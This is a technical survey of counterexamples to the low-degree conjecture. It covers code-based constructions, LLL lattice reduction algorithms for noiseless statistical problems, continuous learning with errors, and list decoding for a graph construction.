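Holmgren and Wein's counterexample on bit strings requires a binary code whose dual distance grows in proportion to its length, with a polynomial-time decoder that corrects a constant fraction of errors. Such codes were known before the conjecture. *Constructions of low-degree and error-correcting ε-biased sets* (Shpilka, 2005) describes one, due to Matsumoto, that is its own dual, so its distance and dual distance are equal, at about 6% of the length. A polynomial-time decoder corrects errors in almost 3% of the positions. Holmgren and Wein took a similar family of codes from an appendix that Venkatesan Guruswami wrote for the journal version, *Constructions of Low-degree and Error-Correcting ε-Biased Generators* (Shpilka, 2009).

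One code in this family has length 1,376,256 and dual distance at least a thirtieth of that. Any 45,875 bits of a random codeword are therefore exactly uniform and independent, so the low-degree advantage is zero through degree 45,875. For data of this size, Hopkins's conjecture with $c=1$ requires only a bounded advantage through a degree of a few hundred. The decoder corrects up to 22,937 errors.

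Resampling noise at rate $\varepsilon=1/240$ redraws about 5,700 bits. About half of these keep their old value by chance, which leaves roughly 2,900 errors. The distinguisher runs the decoder and outputs "planted" if the decoder returns a codeword that differs from the data in at most $2\varepsilon n$ positions, here 11,468. On noisy planted data, the decoder almost always returns such a codeword.

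On null data the distinguisher must almost never find a codeword that close. The Hamming code would fail this requirement because every string of seven coin flips is within one error of a codeword. Each of its 16 codewords has seven neighbours at distance one, and the codewords and their neighbours together make up all 128 strings of seven bits.

With the longer code, most strings are far from any codeword. Since the decoder can correct 22,937 errors, no string lies within that distance of two codewords. The balls of this radius around the codewords, each containing all strings within that distance, therefore do not overlap. Balls of half the radius contain a tiny fraction as many strings, so together they cover only a tiny fraction of all strings. By Holmgren and Wein's bound, a random string falls into one of the smaller balls with probability at most $(r+1)2^{-r}$, where $r$ is the smaller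 radius. For $r=11{,}468$ this is less than $10^{-3400}$, so the distinguisher achieves strong detection.

The noise protected the conjecture against Gaussian elimination but does not protect it here, because the decoder, like the Hamming decoder, infers the positions of the errors from the whole pattern of failed checks. This code has hundreds of thousands of independent checks. The noise does ruin each check taken alone, since the mean of a check with 45,876 positions falls from 1 on a clean codeword to less than $10^{-83}$. Holmgren and Wein's distinguisher works even if an adversary chooses which small fraction of the bits to change.

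The conjecture predicts hardness at every fixed noise rate, so an algorithm that succeeds at one small rate is enough for a counterexample. This distribution satisfies every assumption except permutation invariance, so the conjecture would be false without that assumption.

The distinguisher depends on the order of the bits. Shuffling them would leave the decoder unable to match bits to checks, and only the number of 1s would still be useful. Hsieh and colleagues later proved that no counterexample can rely on that number alone. If every reordering of the bits leaves their distribution unchanged, and the advantage of polynomials vanishes through a degree of order $\log n$, then no test of any kind can reliably detect the planting after noise.

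### Real numbers with full symmetry

A shuffled codeword could still be decoded if each symbol included its original position. Unlike a single bit, a real number can store both a symbol and its position. Holmgren and Wein used this to refute Conjecture 2.2.4 as Hopkins had stated it for real-valued data, with a counterexample that has both permutation invariance and resampling noise.

Their code is a Reed–Solomon code. The sender uses the message symbols as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most $k$ over a finite field, and the codeword lists the polynomial's values at $n$ fixed points. This polynomial is unrelated to the low-degree polynomials used as tests. With arithmetic modulo 7, for example, the line $3+2x$ gives the codeword 3, 5, 0, 2, 4, 6, 1. Exactly one line takes any two given values at two different points, so any two symbols of a random codeword are jointly uniform,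 while three symbols can be enough to show that the data do not lie on a line. In general, any $k+1$ symbols are jointly uniform, and the dual distance is $k+2$.

Two different polynomials of degree at most $k$ agree at no more than $k$ points, so the distance is $n-k$. Efficient decoders handle $r$ errors and $s$ erasures whenever

$$2r+s<n-k.$$

An erasure is a missing symbol whose position is given to the decoder. An error counts as two erasures toward the limit on what the decoder can correct, because the decoder also has to find its position.

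Consider an example with $n=2^{20}$, about a million, and a field of $n$ elements. Under the null distribution, the data are $n$ independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The first 20 binary digits of each number give an index, which specifies one of the $n$ positions in a codeword, and the next 20 give a symbol. Null data therefore consist of random indices with random symbols.

Planted data is built from a random codeword, and each number gets a random index. If a number's index is unique, its symbol is the codeword's symbol at that position. Numbers that share an index each get an independent random symbol, because otherwise their symbols would always match and a test that compared pairs of numbers would detect this. All remaining digits are random. Every number follows the same rule, so the order of the list carries no information and the distribution is permutation invariant.

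If $k$ is about a tenth of $n$, any 100,000 of the numbers have exactly the same joint distribution as under the null, because they contain at most 100,000 symbols of the codeword. The low-degree advantage is therefore zero through degree 100,000.

To detect the planting, the distinguisher puts each symbol back in the position given by its index and treats positions with no symbol or several as erasures. About $1/e$ of the indices, or 37%, occur exactly once, so there are roughly 663,000 erasures. The decoder can still correct more than 130,000 errors. Resampling at a rate of 0.3% replaces about 3,100 of the numbers, and each replacement can affect only the two positions that the old and new numbers point to. This adds at most about 6,300 errors or erasures, well within the decoder's range.

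On null data, about 386,000 random symbols remain after the erasures. The probability that some polynomial with about 105,000 coefficients matches nearly all of them is negligible. The distinguisher therefore outputs "planted" only if the decoder finds a polynomial that matches nearly all the remaining symbols.

Holmgren and Wein trace the failure to the type of noise. Resampling replaces a few entries and leaves the rest unchanged. This is a reasonable model of noise for bits, since a bit has only one digit. But the entries in this example are real numbers, and 99.7% of them keep all 40 digits that the distinguisher uses. The construction does not carry over to entries from a fixed finite set because the number of digits needed grows with $\log n$.

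### Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise

Holmgren and Wein proposed to repair the conjecture by adding a little noise to every number. When the null distribution consists of independent standard Gaussians, the natural choice is Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which Hopkins had also mentioned. It replaces each entry $x$ of the data by

$$\sqrt{1-\delta}\,x+\sqrt{\delta}\,y,$$

where $y$ is a fresh standard Gaussian and $\delta>0$ stays fixed as $n$ grows. The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so null data remain standard Gaussian.

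With $\delta=0.01$, each number shrinks by half a percent and moves by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1. The leading digits remain roughly right, but the later ones become useless. Shannon's formula for the capacity of a Gaussian channel implies that a number with variance 1 can carry at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1/\delta)$ bits through this noise, or about 3.3 bits here. An index into a million positions takes 20 bits, and longer lists need longer indices, so a number can no longer encode its own position.

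Holmgren and Wein knew of no counterexample to the repaired conjecture. Their example on bit strings still showed that it needed permutation invariance.

### What remained of the conjecture

Holmgren and Wein think these results help to determine which problems the low-degree framework applies to, rather than undermining it. This is fair for the familiar problems, because neither construction gives a faster algorithm for planted clique, community detection or sparse PCA. Both distributions are also artificial, with a signal chosen because a decoder for it already existed.

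The examples do weaken the usual argument for the noise condition, that algebraic algorithms break when the data contain errors. Reed–Solomon decoding uses algebra over a finite field, yet it tolerates a constant fraction of errors. After 2020, the case for the conjecture on binary data had to rely on both noise and symmetry.

The symmetry condition also did not exactly fit some of the problems people cared about. Holmgren and Wein give the example of the spiked Wishart model, in which the data are a table of Gaussian samples with extra variance in a hidden direction. The samples can be relabelled among themselves, and so can the coordinates, but samples cannot be exchanged with coordinates, so the model satisfies only a mild generalisation of Hopkins's condition.

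Nobody had yet refuted the conjecture for binary data with both permutation invariance and resampling noise. This was possible with graphs but not with bit strings, because relabelling the vertices of a graph moves whole rows of its adjacency matrix, and each row contains $n-1$ bits, enough to store a position many times over. A code for graphs would have to tolerate both an unknown relabelling and errors in a constant fraction of the edges. Buhai and colleagues built one in 2025 using list decoding, which returns a short list of candidates when there are too many errors for a unique answer, but their distinguisher took quasi-polynomial time. Mao achieved polynomial time in July 2026 by using Reed–Muller codes instead.

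## 2021 to 2022: lattice basis reduction succeeds where low-degree tests fail

Holmgren and Wein had designed their planted distributions to make low-degree polynomials fail. In 2021 and early 2022, three groups found efficient algorithms for problems people already studied, at sample sizes where low-degree polynomials or closely related methods fail. All three used lattice basis reduction, a method from 1982 for finding short integer combinations of given vectors. Their algorithms need roughly as many samples as the data have dimensions, but work only if the hidden pattern holds almost exactly.

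### Lattices and the LLL algorithm

A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some linearly independent vectors, which form a basis of the lattice. Every lattice in two or more dimensions has many bases. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ generate all integer points in the plane, but so do $(1000,1)$ and $(999,1)$, whose difference is $(1,0)$. Long, nearly parallel basis vectors like these can make short vectors hard to find. In high dimensions, nobody knows an efficient way to find the shortest nonzero vector. Kalbach and Chinburg (2024), in *LLL Algorithm for Lattice Basis Reduction*, note that even finding a vector within a factor $\sqrt2$ of the shortest length is thought to be NP-hard.

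The algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász (LLL) runs in polynomial time and settles for a fairly short vector. It works on an ordered basis $b_1,\dots,b_n$. Let $b_i^*$ be the part of $b_i$ perpendicular to all earlier basis vectors, and let $\mu_{ij}=\langle b_i,b_j^*\rangle/\langle b_j^*,b_j^*\rangle$ measure how far $b_i$ leans along $b_j^*$. LLL alternates two operations:

1. Size reduction: subtract from $b_i$ the nearest integer multiple of each earlier vector, until every $|\mu_{ij}|$ is at most $1/2$.
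2. Swap: if $\|b_i^*\|^2<(\tfrac34-\mu_{i,i-1}^2)\,\|b_{i-1}^*\|^2$, exchange $b_i$ and $b_{i-1}$ and go back one place. Otherwise move on to the next vector.

Kalbach and Chinburg apply LLL to the basis $(2,3,1)$, $(1,2,-1)$ and $(-2,-2,2)$. LLL first swaps the first two vectors, then subtracts $(1,2,-1)$ from $(2,3,1)$ to get $(1,1,2)$. Adding $(1,2,-1)$ to the third vector gives $(-1,0,1)$, which two swaps bring to the front. Adding $(-1,0,1)$ to $(1,2,-1)$ gives $(0,2,0)$, and the algorithm stops with $(-1,0,1)$, $(0,2,0)$ and $(1,1,2)$. The length of the longest vector falls from 3.7 to 2.4, and that of the shortest from 2.4 to 1.4.

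For integer vectors, the procedure stops quickly. The product of the squared volumes spanned by the first vector, the first two vectors, and so on is a positive integer. Size reduction does not change this product, and each swap shrinks it by at least a quarter, so the number of swaps is at most logarithmic in its starting value.

When LLL stops, each $\|b_{i+1}^*\|^2$ is at least half of $\|b_i^*\|^2$, because $\tfrac34-\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. So $\|b_i^*\|$ is at least $2^{-(i-1)/2}\|b_1\|$. Any nonzero lattice vector is an integer combination of the basis vectors. If $b_i$ is the last one with a nonzero coefficient, the lattice vector is at least as long as $b_i^*$, because that coefficient is an integer. Therefore $b_1$ is at most $2^{(n-1)/2}$ times as long as the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice.

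For three vectors this factor is 2, but for 101 vectors it is about $10^{15}$. The guarantee is weak for most lattices, but if one vector is shorter by more than this factor than every other vector in the lattice, apart from its own multiples, LLL must find it. The statistical applications all construct a lattice with this property.

### Signs hidden in Gaussian data

Zadik, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, studied data with a hidden unit vector $u$ in $d$ dimensions. Each sample has the form

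$$z_i=x_iu+g_i,$$

where $x_i$ is a random sign and $g_i$ is standard Gaussian noise in the $d-1$ directions perpendicular to $u$. The samples therefore lie on two parallel sheets, one on each side of the origin. Under the null distribution they are standard Gaussian in all $d$ directions.

It is hard to detect the sheets from simple averages because a random sign has mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard Gaussian. The fourth moment is 1 for the sign and 3 for the Gaussian, but the direction $u$ is unknown, so a low-degree test has to find this difference among all possible directions. Low-degree polynomials fail when there are far fewer than $d^2$ samples.

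The algorithm uses the fact that $\langle z_i,u\rangle=x_i$ holds exactly for every sample. Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so one can compute real coefficients $\lambda_i$ with $\sum_i\lambda_iz_i=0$. Taking the inner product with $u$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d+1}\lambda_ix_i=\Big\langle\sum_{i=1}^{d+1}\lambda_iz_i,\;u\Big\rangle=0.$$

This equation no longer contains the unknown direction, so its only unknowns are the signs. These form an integer relation among the known coefficients, meaning a list of integers, not all zero, that makes the weighted sum of the coefficients equal zero.

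### Three samples in the plane

Suppose $d=2$ and $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$, with hidden signs $+1,-1,+1$. Three possible samples are

$$z_1=(0.26904,\;1.04822),\quad z_2=(-1.63128,\;-0.02654),\quad z_3=(1.18896,\;0.35828).$$

Someone who sees only these samples can solve for their linear dependence:

$$-1843\,z_1+3833\,z_2+5676\,z_3=0.$$

The signs must therefore satisfy $-1843x_1+3833x_2+5676x_3=0$, and $(x_1,x_2,x_3)=(1,-1,1)$ does, since $-1843-3833+5676=0$. One could find these three signs by trying every combination, but 101 samples have about $10^{30}$ combinations, which is too many to try.

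LLL instead receives the vectors $(-1843M,1,0,0)$, $(3833M,0,1,0)$ and $(5676M,0,0,1)$, with a large weight such as $M=10{,}000$. Combining $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ copies of them gives

$$\big(M(-1843m_1+3833m_2+5676m_3),\;m_1,\;m_2,\;m_3\big).$$

If the integers satisfy the equation, the first entry is zero. Otherwise it is at least 10,000 in size, which makes the vector long. The hidden signs give the vector $(0,1,-1,1)$, of length about 1.7. The shortest lattice vector that is not a multiple of this one is $(0,3170,2506,-663)$, of length about 4,095. LLL returns a vector at most twice as long as the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice, so it can only return the hidden signs, possibly all reversed. The equations $\langle z_1,u\rangle=1$ and $\langle z_2,u\rangle=-1$ then give $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$, or $-u$ if the signs are reversed.

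The same calculation can serve as a distinguisher. The shortest relation here is 1.7 units long, whereas three coefficients of this size with no signs hidden in them typically have one dozens of units long.

The false relations are long because the coefficients have many digits. Dividing the coefficients by the first one and rounding to two decimals leaves them in the proportion $25:-52:-77$. The hidden signs still satisfy the equation, since $25+52-77=0$, but now so does $(43,34,-9)$, whose length is only 56. With each further digit, small integers are less likely to satisfy the equation by accident.

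### What the method achieves in high dimensions

In $d$ dimensions, Zadik and colleagues truncate the coefficients after a fixed number of binary digits and add one coordinate to absorb the rounding error. They prove that, except with exponentially small probability, every lattice vector that does not encode a multiple of the hidden signs is longer than $2^{2d}$. For $d=100$, this bound is about $10^{60}$, while the vector that encodes the signs has length at most about 100. Even with LLL's worst-case approximation factor, the vector it returns is shorter than $10^{18}$.

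To prove this, they have to show that no wrong list of integers nearly satisfies the equation. The coefficients depend on one another because they all come from determinants of the same samples. The available bound on the probability that a wrong list comes within $\epsilon$ of satisfying the equation shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon^{1/d}$, so $\epsilon$ must be extremely small for the bound to cover every wrong list at once. Their algorithm therefore keeps about $d^4(\log d)^2$ binary digits of each coefficient, which is more than two billion for $d=100$. The running time is polynomial, but the algorithm is impractical with these settings.

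In 1,000 dimensions, low-degree polynomials need about a million samples, or $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier lower bounds show that sum-of-squares relaxations need at least about 32,000, or $d^{3/2}$, and the researchers who proved them conjectured that the true requirement is also $d^2$. LLL needs 1,001. No method can do much better, because $d-1$ samples do not determine $u$ even if the signs are known. The resulting $d-1$ linear equations leave a line of candidates, which typically meets the unit sphere in two points, and the data do not distinguish between them.

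Two familiar problems have this structure. One is clustering, where the task is to sort samples from two Gaussian clouds by cloud, given that the centres $\pm u$ and the common covariance are unknown. Davis, Diaz and Wang conjectured in 2021 that this is computationally hard for sample sizes between $d$ and $d^2$. Zadik and colleagues refuted the conjecture for clouds with zero variance in the direction $u$, under mild conditions on their shape in the other directions.

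The other problem is to find a vector of signs inside a random subspace. If the rows of a matrix $Z$ are the $n$ samples, then $Zu$ is the list of hidden signs, so the $d$-dimensional space spanned by the columns of $Z$ contains a vector with all entries $\pm1$. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* states that low-degree algorithms require $d$ to be well below $\sqrt n$, while LLL succeeds for every $d$ up to $n-1$. For vectors with 10,000 entries, low-degree algorithms therefore need a subspace of dimension well below 100, while LLL works up to dimension 9,999.

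LLL had closed gaps of this kind before, for example in regression with discrete coefficients. But according to Zadik and colleagues, theirs was the first such case where both low-degree and sum-of-squares lower bounds had suggested the problem was hard. Until then, Gaussian elimination on exact linear equations seemed to be the only efficient algorithm that could succeed despite both kinds of lower bound.

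### More general hidden patterns, and the cost of noise

Diakonikolas and Kane independently found a similar algorithm that allows more general patterns, in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021). In non-Gaussian component analysis, the data are standard Gaussian in every direction but one, along which they follow some other distribution $A$. If $A$ has the same first $k$ moments as a Gaussian, the obvious method is to estimate moment $k+1$, which takes roughly $d^{k+1}$ samples.

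A distribution on ten suitably chosen values can match the first 19 moments of a Gaussian. Estimating the 20th moment in 100 dimensions would take about $10^{40}$ samples. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and Kane takes 200 if it is given the ten values. In $d$ dimensions it uses $2d$ samples and succeeds with constant probability. Each hidden coordinate is an integer combination of the ten values, with one coefficient equal to 1 and the other nine equal to 0, and the algorithm uses LLL to search for these coefficients.

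Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data, did not rule this out. The general bound for this problem divides $d^{\Omega(k)}$ by the chi-squared divergence between $A$ and a Gaussian. This divergence is infinite when $A$ is discrete, so the bound becomes trivial. Low-degree and sum-of-squares lower bounds did exist for some discrete cases, such as distributions on $-1$, 0 and 1, and LLL succeeds in those cases despite them.

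Using $2d$ samples instead of $d+1$ also makes the method less sensitive to noise. Suppose the hidden coordinate is only close to an integer. With $d+1$ samples there is one relation to satisfy, and LLL may return integers as large as about $2^{d/2}$. There are about $2^{d^2/2}$ lists of integers of that size, so some list will satisfy the relation by accident to within about $2^{-d^2/2}$. If the noise is larger than this, LLL may return the accidental list instead of the true one. For $d=100$, the noise has to be below about $10^{-1500}$.

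$2d$ samples give $d$ independent relations, and a false list has to satisfy all of them. LLL may now return integers as large as $2^d$, which allows about $2^{2d^2}$ lists, but the accidental error in each relation is then typically about $2^{-2d}$, or $10^{-60}$ for $d=100$. Diakonikolas and Kane see little room for further improvement, because the gap between the shortest vector and the one LLL finds remains exponential.

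Double-precision arithmetic rounds numbers to about 16 significant digits. By the rough count above, rounding the samples this way adds too much noise once $d$ exceeds about 26, even with $2d$ samples. In practice LLL often finds shorter vectors than it is guaranteed to find, so the limit may be somewhat higher, but measured data would still be far too imprecise.

By comparison, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise that Holmgren and Wein had proposed in 2020 changes the inner products $\langle z_i,u\rangle$ at $\delta=0.01$ from exactly $\pm1$ to about $\pm0.995$, with random errors of about 0.1. LLL cannot tolerate errors this large. But the fourth moment along $u$ rises only from 1 to 1.04, still far from the Gaussian value of 3, so a method based on that moment works almost as well as before.

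### Periodic neurons

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, considered a learning problem. A learner sees Gaussian inputs $x_i$ in $d$ dimensions with labels

$$y_i=\cos(2\pi\gamma\langle w,x_i\rangle)+\xi_i,$$

where $w$ is a hidden unit vector, $\gamma$ is the frequency and $\xi_i$ is an error of size at most $\beta$. A small neural network with one hidden layer can approximate such a function well. Yet earlier work had shown that gradient-based methods and statistical query algorithms fail to learn it when $\gamma$ is large, even without any errors in the labels.

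LLL learns it from $d+1$ samples when the errors are tiny. The arccosine of a label gives a known number $t_i$ between 0 and $1/2$ such that, without errors,

$$\gamma\langle w,x_i\rangle=\epsilon_it_i+K_i$$

for some unknown sign $\epsilon_i$ and unknown integer $K_i$. As before, there are coefficients with $\sum_i\lambda_ix_i=0$, which gives $\sum_i\epsilon_i\lambda_it_i+\sum_iK_i\lambda_i=0$. The unknown signs and integers form an integer relation among the $2d+2$ known numbers $\lambda_it_i$ and $\lambda_i$. Once LLL has found it, only a system of linear equations for $w$ remains.

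The proof allows errors up to $\exp(-(d\log d)^3)$. For $d=10$ this is about $10^{-5300}$, while the smallest positive number that double precision can represent is about $10^{-324}$.

The same algorithm solves noiseless phase retrieval, in which one recovers a $d$-dimensional vector from the absolute values of its inner products with random vectors. Many researchers thought approximate message passing, an iterative method from statistical physics, was optimal among polynomial-time algorithms for this problem. It needs about $1.128d$ measurements, but LLL needs only $d+1$. Andoni and colleagues had already achieved this with a very similar algorithm in 2017.

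### Continuous learning with errors

There is evidence, independent of low-degree polynomials, about how much noise makes one of these problems hard for every efficient algorithm. It comes from learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations modulo an integer $q$ when each right-hand side has a small error. *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (2025) describes LWE as a cornerstone of post-quantum cryptography, the search for codes that quantum computers cannot break.

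Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced a version with real numbers. In continuous learning with errors (CLWE), each sample consists of a Gaussian vector $y_i$ and the number

$$z_i=\gamma\langle y_i,w\rangle+e_i \pmod 1,$$

where $w$ is a hidden unit vector and $e_i$ is Gaussian noise of width $\beta$. Under the null distribution, $z_i$ is uniform on $[0,1)$ and independent of $y_i$. In a homogeneous variant one keeps, in effect, only the vectors with $z_i$ close to 0. These lie on parallel sheets, known as Gaussian pancakes, about $1/\gamma$ apart and $\beta/\gamma$ thick.

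Bruna and colleagues proved that if $\gamma\ge2\sqrt d$ and $\gamma/\beta$ is at most polynomial in $d$, then an efficient algorithm for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm that approximates short vectors in every lattice to within a polynomial factor. Cryptographers widely believe that no such quantum algorithm exists. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gave a direct reduction from LWE, which provides similar evidence of hardness without the quantum step. Some claims that hidden behaviour in trained models is hard to detect rely on CLWE being hard.

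The main step of the 2020 reduction is short. Suppose that one has a point $t=v+w$, where $v$ belongs to the dual of a lattice $L$, meaning that its inner product with every vector in $L$ is an integer, and $w$ is a small unknown displacement. For any $y$ in $L$,

$$\langle y,t\rangle=\langle y,v\rangle+\langle y,w\rangle=\langle y,w\rangle \pmod 1.$$

So random lattice vectors $y$, paired with $\langle y,t\rangle$ modulo 1, look almost like CLWE samples with hidden direction $w$. The remaining difference is that $y$ lies on a lattice, while in CLWE it is Gaussian. Adding Gaussian noise removes this difference, so a CLWE algorithm can recover $w$. A quantum procedure uses such solutions to produce shorter and shorter lattice vectors. Because the reduction has to add noise, it gives no evidence that the noiseless problem is hard.

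The noiseless problem is easy. Bruna and colleagues used LLL to find integer combinations of the vectors $y_i$ that are almost zero. For such a combination $y$, $\gamma\langle y,w\rangle$ is so small that reducing it modulo 1 changes nothing, which leaves an ordinary linear equation for $w$. Their method uses about $d^2$ samples, and Song and colleagues reduced this to $d+1$. The integer coefficients can be very large, and they multiply any noise in the $z_i$, so the method fails unless that noise is exponentially small.

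Such data contain almost no low-degree information. With $d=100$ and $\gamma=20$, the variance of noiseless pancakes along the hidden direction differs from the Gaussian value by only about $10^{-543}$. This difference is too small to detect with any realistic number of samples, but LLL finds the direction from 101 exact samples.

Nobody has proved how hard CLWE is when the noise lies between exponentially small, where LLL works, and inverse-polynomial, where CLWE is as hard as the lattice problems. Song and colleagues conjecture that it stays hard for noise such as $\exp(-\sqrt d)$, because an algorithm for CLWE with noise $\beta$ should approximate shortest vectors to within a factor of about $d/\beta$, and no known polynomial-time algorithm achieves factors as small as $\exp(\sqrt d)$. At $\beta=2^{-d/2}$, the factor $d/\beta$ is larger than the one LLL already guarantees, so an efficient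 algorithm for CLWE would imply nothing new about lattices.

The same division appears in ordinary LWE. According to *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024), LLL succeeds when the modulus is exponentially larger than the errors, while for suitable polynomial ratios of modulus to error the fastest known algorithms take exponential time.

### What the exception means for hardness claims

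Diakonikolas and Kane concluded that their algorithm did not cast doubt on the low-degree conjecture, because Hopkins had predicted hardness only after noise is added, and with noise their problem seems to be hard. On this reading, LLL, like Gaussian elimination, illustrates why the conjecture includes the noise condition. Buhai and colleagues took the same view in 2025, listing both algorithms among those that noise tolerance is supposed to exclude.

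This defence of the conjecture is correct. CLWE gives it some independent support, because the claim that noise makes CLWE hard rests on a reduction from lattice problems. But nobody has a comparable reduction for the two-sheet problem with hidden signs. If the noise along $u$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, exact clustering is possible in principle once $\sigma$ is below about $1/\sqrt{2\log d}$, or 0.27 in 1,000 dimensions. LLL works only when $\sigma$ is exponentially small. Zadik and colleagues leave open whether some other efficient algorithm works between these values with a number of samples proportional to $d$.

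They also draw a more cautious conclusion about practice. Researchers had often dismissed Gaussian elimination as a special case because realistic problems are noisy. The two-sheet problem is very noisy, since every sample is Gaussian in $d-1$ of its $d$ directions. It counts as noiseless only because there is no noise in the one direction that contains the signal. Hopkins's condition requires noise that does not depend on the signal, and data that look random may not satisfy it.

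This matters most for claims that rely on the looser low-degree heuristic. Before taking low-degree failure as evidence of hardness for real-valued data, one should check whether the hidden signal forces any exact relation, and whether the claimed hardness would still hold if the data were rounded to a few digits. Rounding destroys LLL's advantage, so evidence that the rounded problem is hard is not evidence that the exact problem is hard.

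Zadik and colleagues apply the same caution to the exact planted clique problem, which also fails Hopkins's noise condition. They know of no way to use LLL on it, but they see no principled reason to infer its hardness from low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds alone. They suggest somewhat more confidence that the noisy version is hard. Nobody has found a faster algorithm for exact cliques in decades, which is still evidence of hardness, though of a different kind.

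Later work has found more uses for LLL but has not made it robust to noise. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* lists five papers in which LLL broke a suspected computational barrier, and notes that all of these results depend on the problem being noiseless in some sense. *Recovery of Integer Signals from Limited DFT Samples* (2026) uses lattice methods to recover integer-valued signals from part of their Fourier transform. Stronger kinds of basis reduction guarantee shorter vectors and might tolerate more noise, but according to the same paper, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for these reductions.

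## 2025: a symmetric, noise-tolerant counterexample in quasi-polynomial time

In 2025, Buhai and colleagues refuted the broad form of Hopkins's conjecture, which matches every degree to a running time. Their counterexample uses binary data and has both permutation invariance and resampling noise. For every small enough noise rate $\varepsilon$, they constructed a permutation-invariant distribution on graphs whose low-degree advantage is zero through degree about $n^{1-6\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, under the broad form, a distinguisher would therefore need time of about $n$ to the power $n^{0.94}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, but theirs takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$.

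### A polynomial hidden in a graph

The construction stores a Reed–Solomon codeword in the edges of a graph. In 2020, Holmgren and Wein stored each symbol of such a codeword, together with its position, in a single real number, so the codeword could still be recovered after the numbers were shuffled. An edge holds only one bit, so Buhai and colleagues encode a position and a symbol in a vertex's edges to about $2\log_2 n$ special vertices.

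Take $n=2^{20}$, or about a million vertices, and a finite field with $2^{20}$ elements, so that 20 bits describe one element. One can sample a planted graph as follows:

1. Choose a random polynomial $p$ with $m$ coefficients in the field.
2. Set aside 40 special vertices, and let half of all vertices be carriers. Give each carrier a random field element $\alpha$, its point, and the value $\beta=p(\alpha)$. If several carriers have the same point, give each of them an independent random value instead.
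3. Use the 20 bits of $\alpha$ to decide which of the first 20 special vertices the carrier is joined to, and the 20 bits of $\beta$ to do the same for the other 20.
4. Flip a fair coin for every other pair of vertices.
5. Shuffle the vertex labels.

The shuffle makes the distribution permutation invariant. The points and values occupy about 21 million of the graph's 550 billion pairs. Half of these 21 million record the points, which are random bits anyway, so only the 10 million or so that record values can reveal the planting.

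### Why small sets of edges look random

Suppose someone inspects fewer than $m$ pairs of vertices in a planted graph, knowing which vertices are special, which are carriers and what the points are. These pairs involve bits of fewer than $m$ values. A polynomial with $m$ random coefficients takes independent, uniformly random values at any $m$ distinct points, and carriers that share a point have random values by construction. The inspected bits of the values are therefore fair, independent coin flips, whatever the points are.

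Since the points also consist of fair coin flips, the inspected pairs have jointly the same distribution as in a random graph. This holds for every fixed shuffle of the labels, so it also holds for a random one. The planted distribution is therefore $(m-1)$-wise uniform, and the advantage is zero through degree $m-1$. Increasing $m$ strengthens the predicted hardness but makes the polynomial harder to recover from noisy data.

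### Reading the graph after noise

The distinguisher tries every ordered list of 40 vertices. For each list and every other vertex $j$, it reads a pair $(\alpha_j,\beta_j)$ from the edges between $j$ and the listed vertices. It discards pairs whose point occurs more than once, then searches for a polynomial with at most $m$ coefficients that fits many of the remaining pairs. If it finds one for any list, it outputs "planted".

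One of the lists contains the special vertices in the right order. With that list and resampling noise at rate $\varepsilon=0.01$, none of the 40 bits in a carrier's pair is redrawn with probability $0.99^{40}$, or about 0.67. The share of correct pairs is higher, about 0.82, because a redrawn bit keeps its old value half the time. In their proof, Buhai and colleagues count only pairs with no redrawn bits.

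The other half of the vertices, which are not carriers, are a bigger obstacle. The distinguisher cannot separate them from the carriers, so it reads random pairs from them as well. About 386,000 of the million or so vertices have a point that no other vertex shares. About 120,000 of these are carriers with an untouched pair that fits the polynomial, and most of the other pairs are wrong.

The share of correct pairs also falls as the graph grows, because describing a field element takes more bits and the noise acts on each bit separately. With $2^{100}$ vertices, a pair has 200 bits and escapes the noise with probability only 0.13. In general, this probability is

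$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2\log_2 n}\approx n^{-2.9\,\varepsilon},$$

which tends to zero. In Holmgren and Wein's construction with real numbers, most symbols survived the noise however long the list was, so an ordinary decoder was enough.

An ordinary Reed–Solomon decoder needs more than half of the pairs to be correct, or about 208,000 of 386,000 when $m=30{,}000$. Buhai and colleagues therefore use a list decoder, which returns every polynomial that fits enough of the pairs.

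### How list decoding works

A small example shows how a decoder can succeed when no answer has a majority. Take arithmetic modulo 11 and ten pairs with $x=0,1,\dots,9$ and

$$y=3,\,5,\,7,\,9,\,0,\,9,\,3,\,8,\,2,\,7.$$

The first five pairs lie on the line $y=3+2x$ and the last five on $y=6+5x$. An ordinary decoder would need six pairs on one line. A list decoder should return both lines, even though its input doesn't indicate which pairs belong together.

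The decoder first looks for a nonzero polynomial $Q(x,y)$ of total degree at most 4 that is zero at all ten pairs. Such a polynomial has 15 coefficients and only ten linear equations to satisfy, so a solution exists and linear algebra finds it. Substituting the first line for $y$ gives $Q(x,\,3+2x)$, a polynomial in $x$ of degree at most 4 with zeros at $x=0,1,2,3,4$. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most 4 has at most four zeros, so $Q(x,\,3+2x)$ is the zero polynomial and $y-3-2x$ is a factor of $Q$. By the same argument, so is $y-6-5x$. The decoder then factors $Q$, reads off both lines, and checks how many pairs each one fits.

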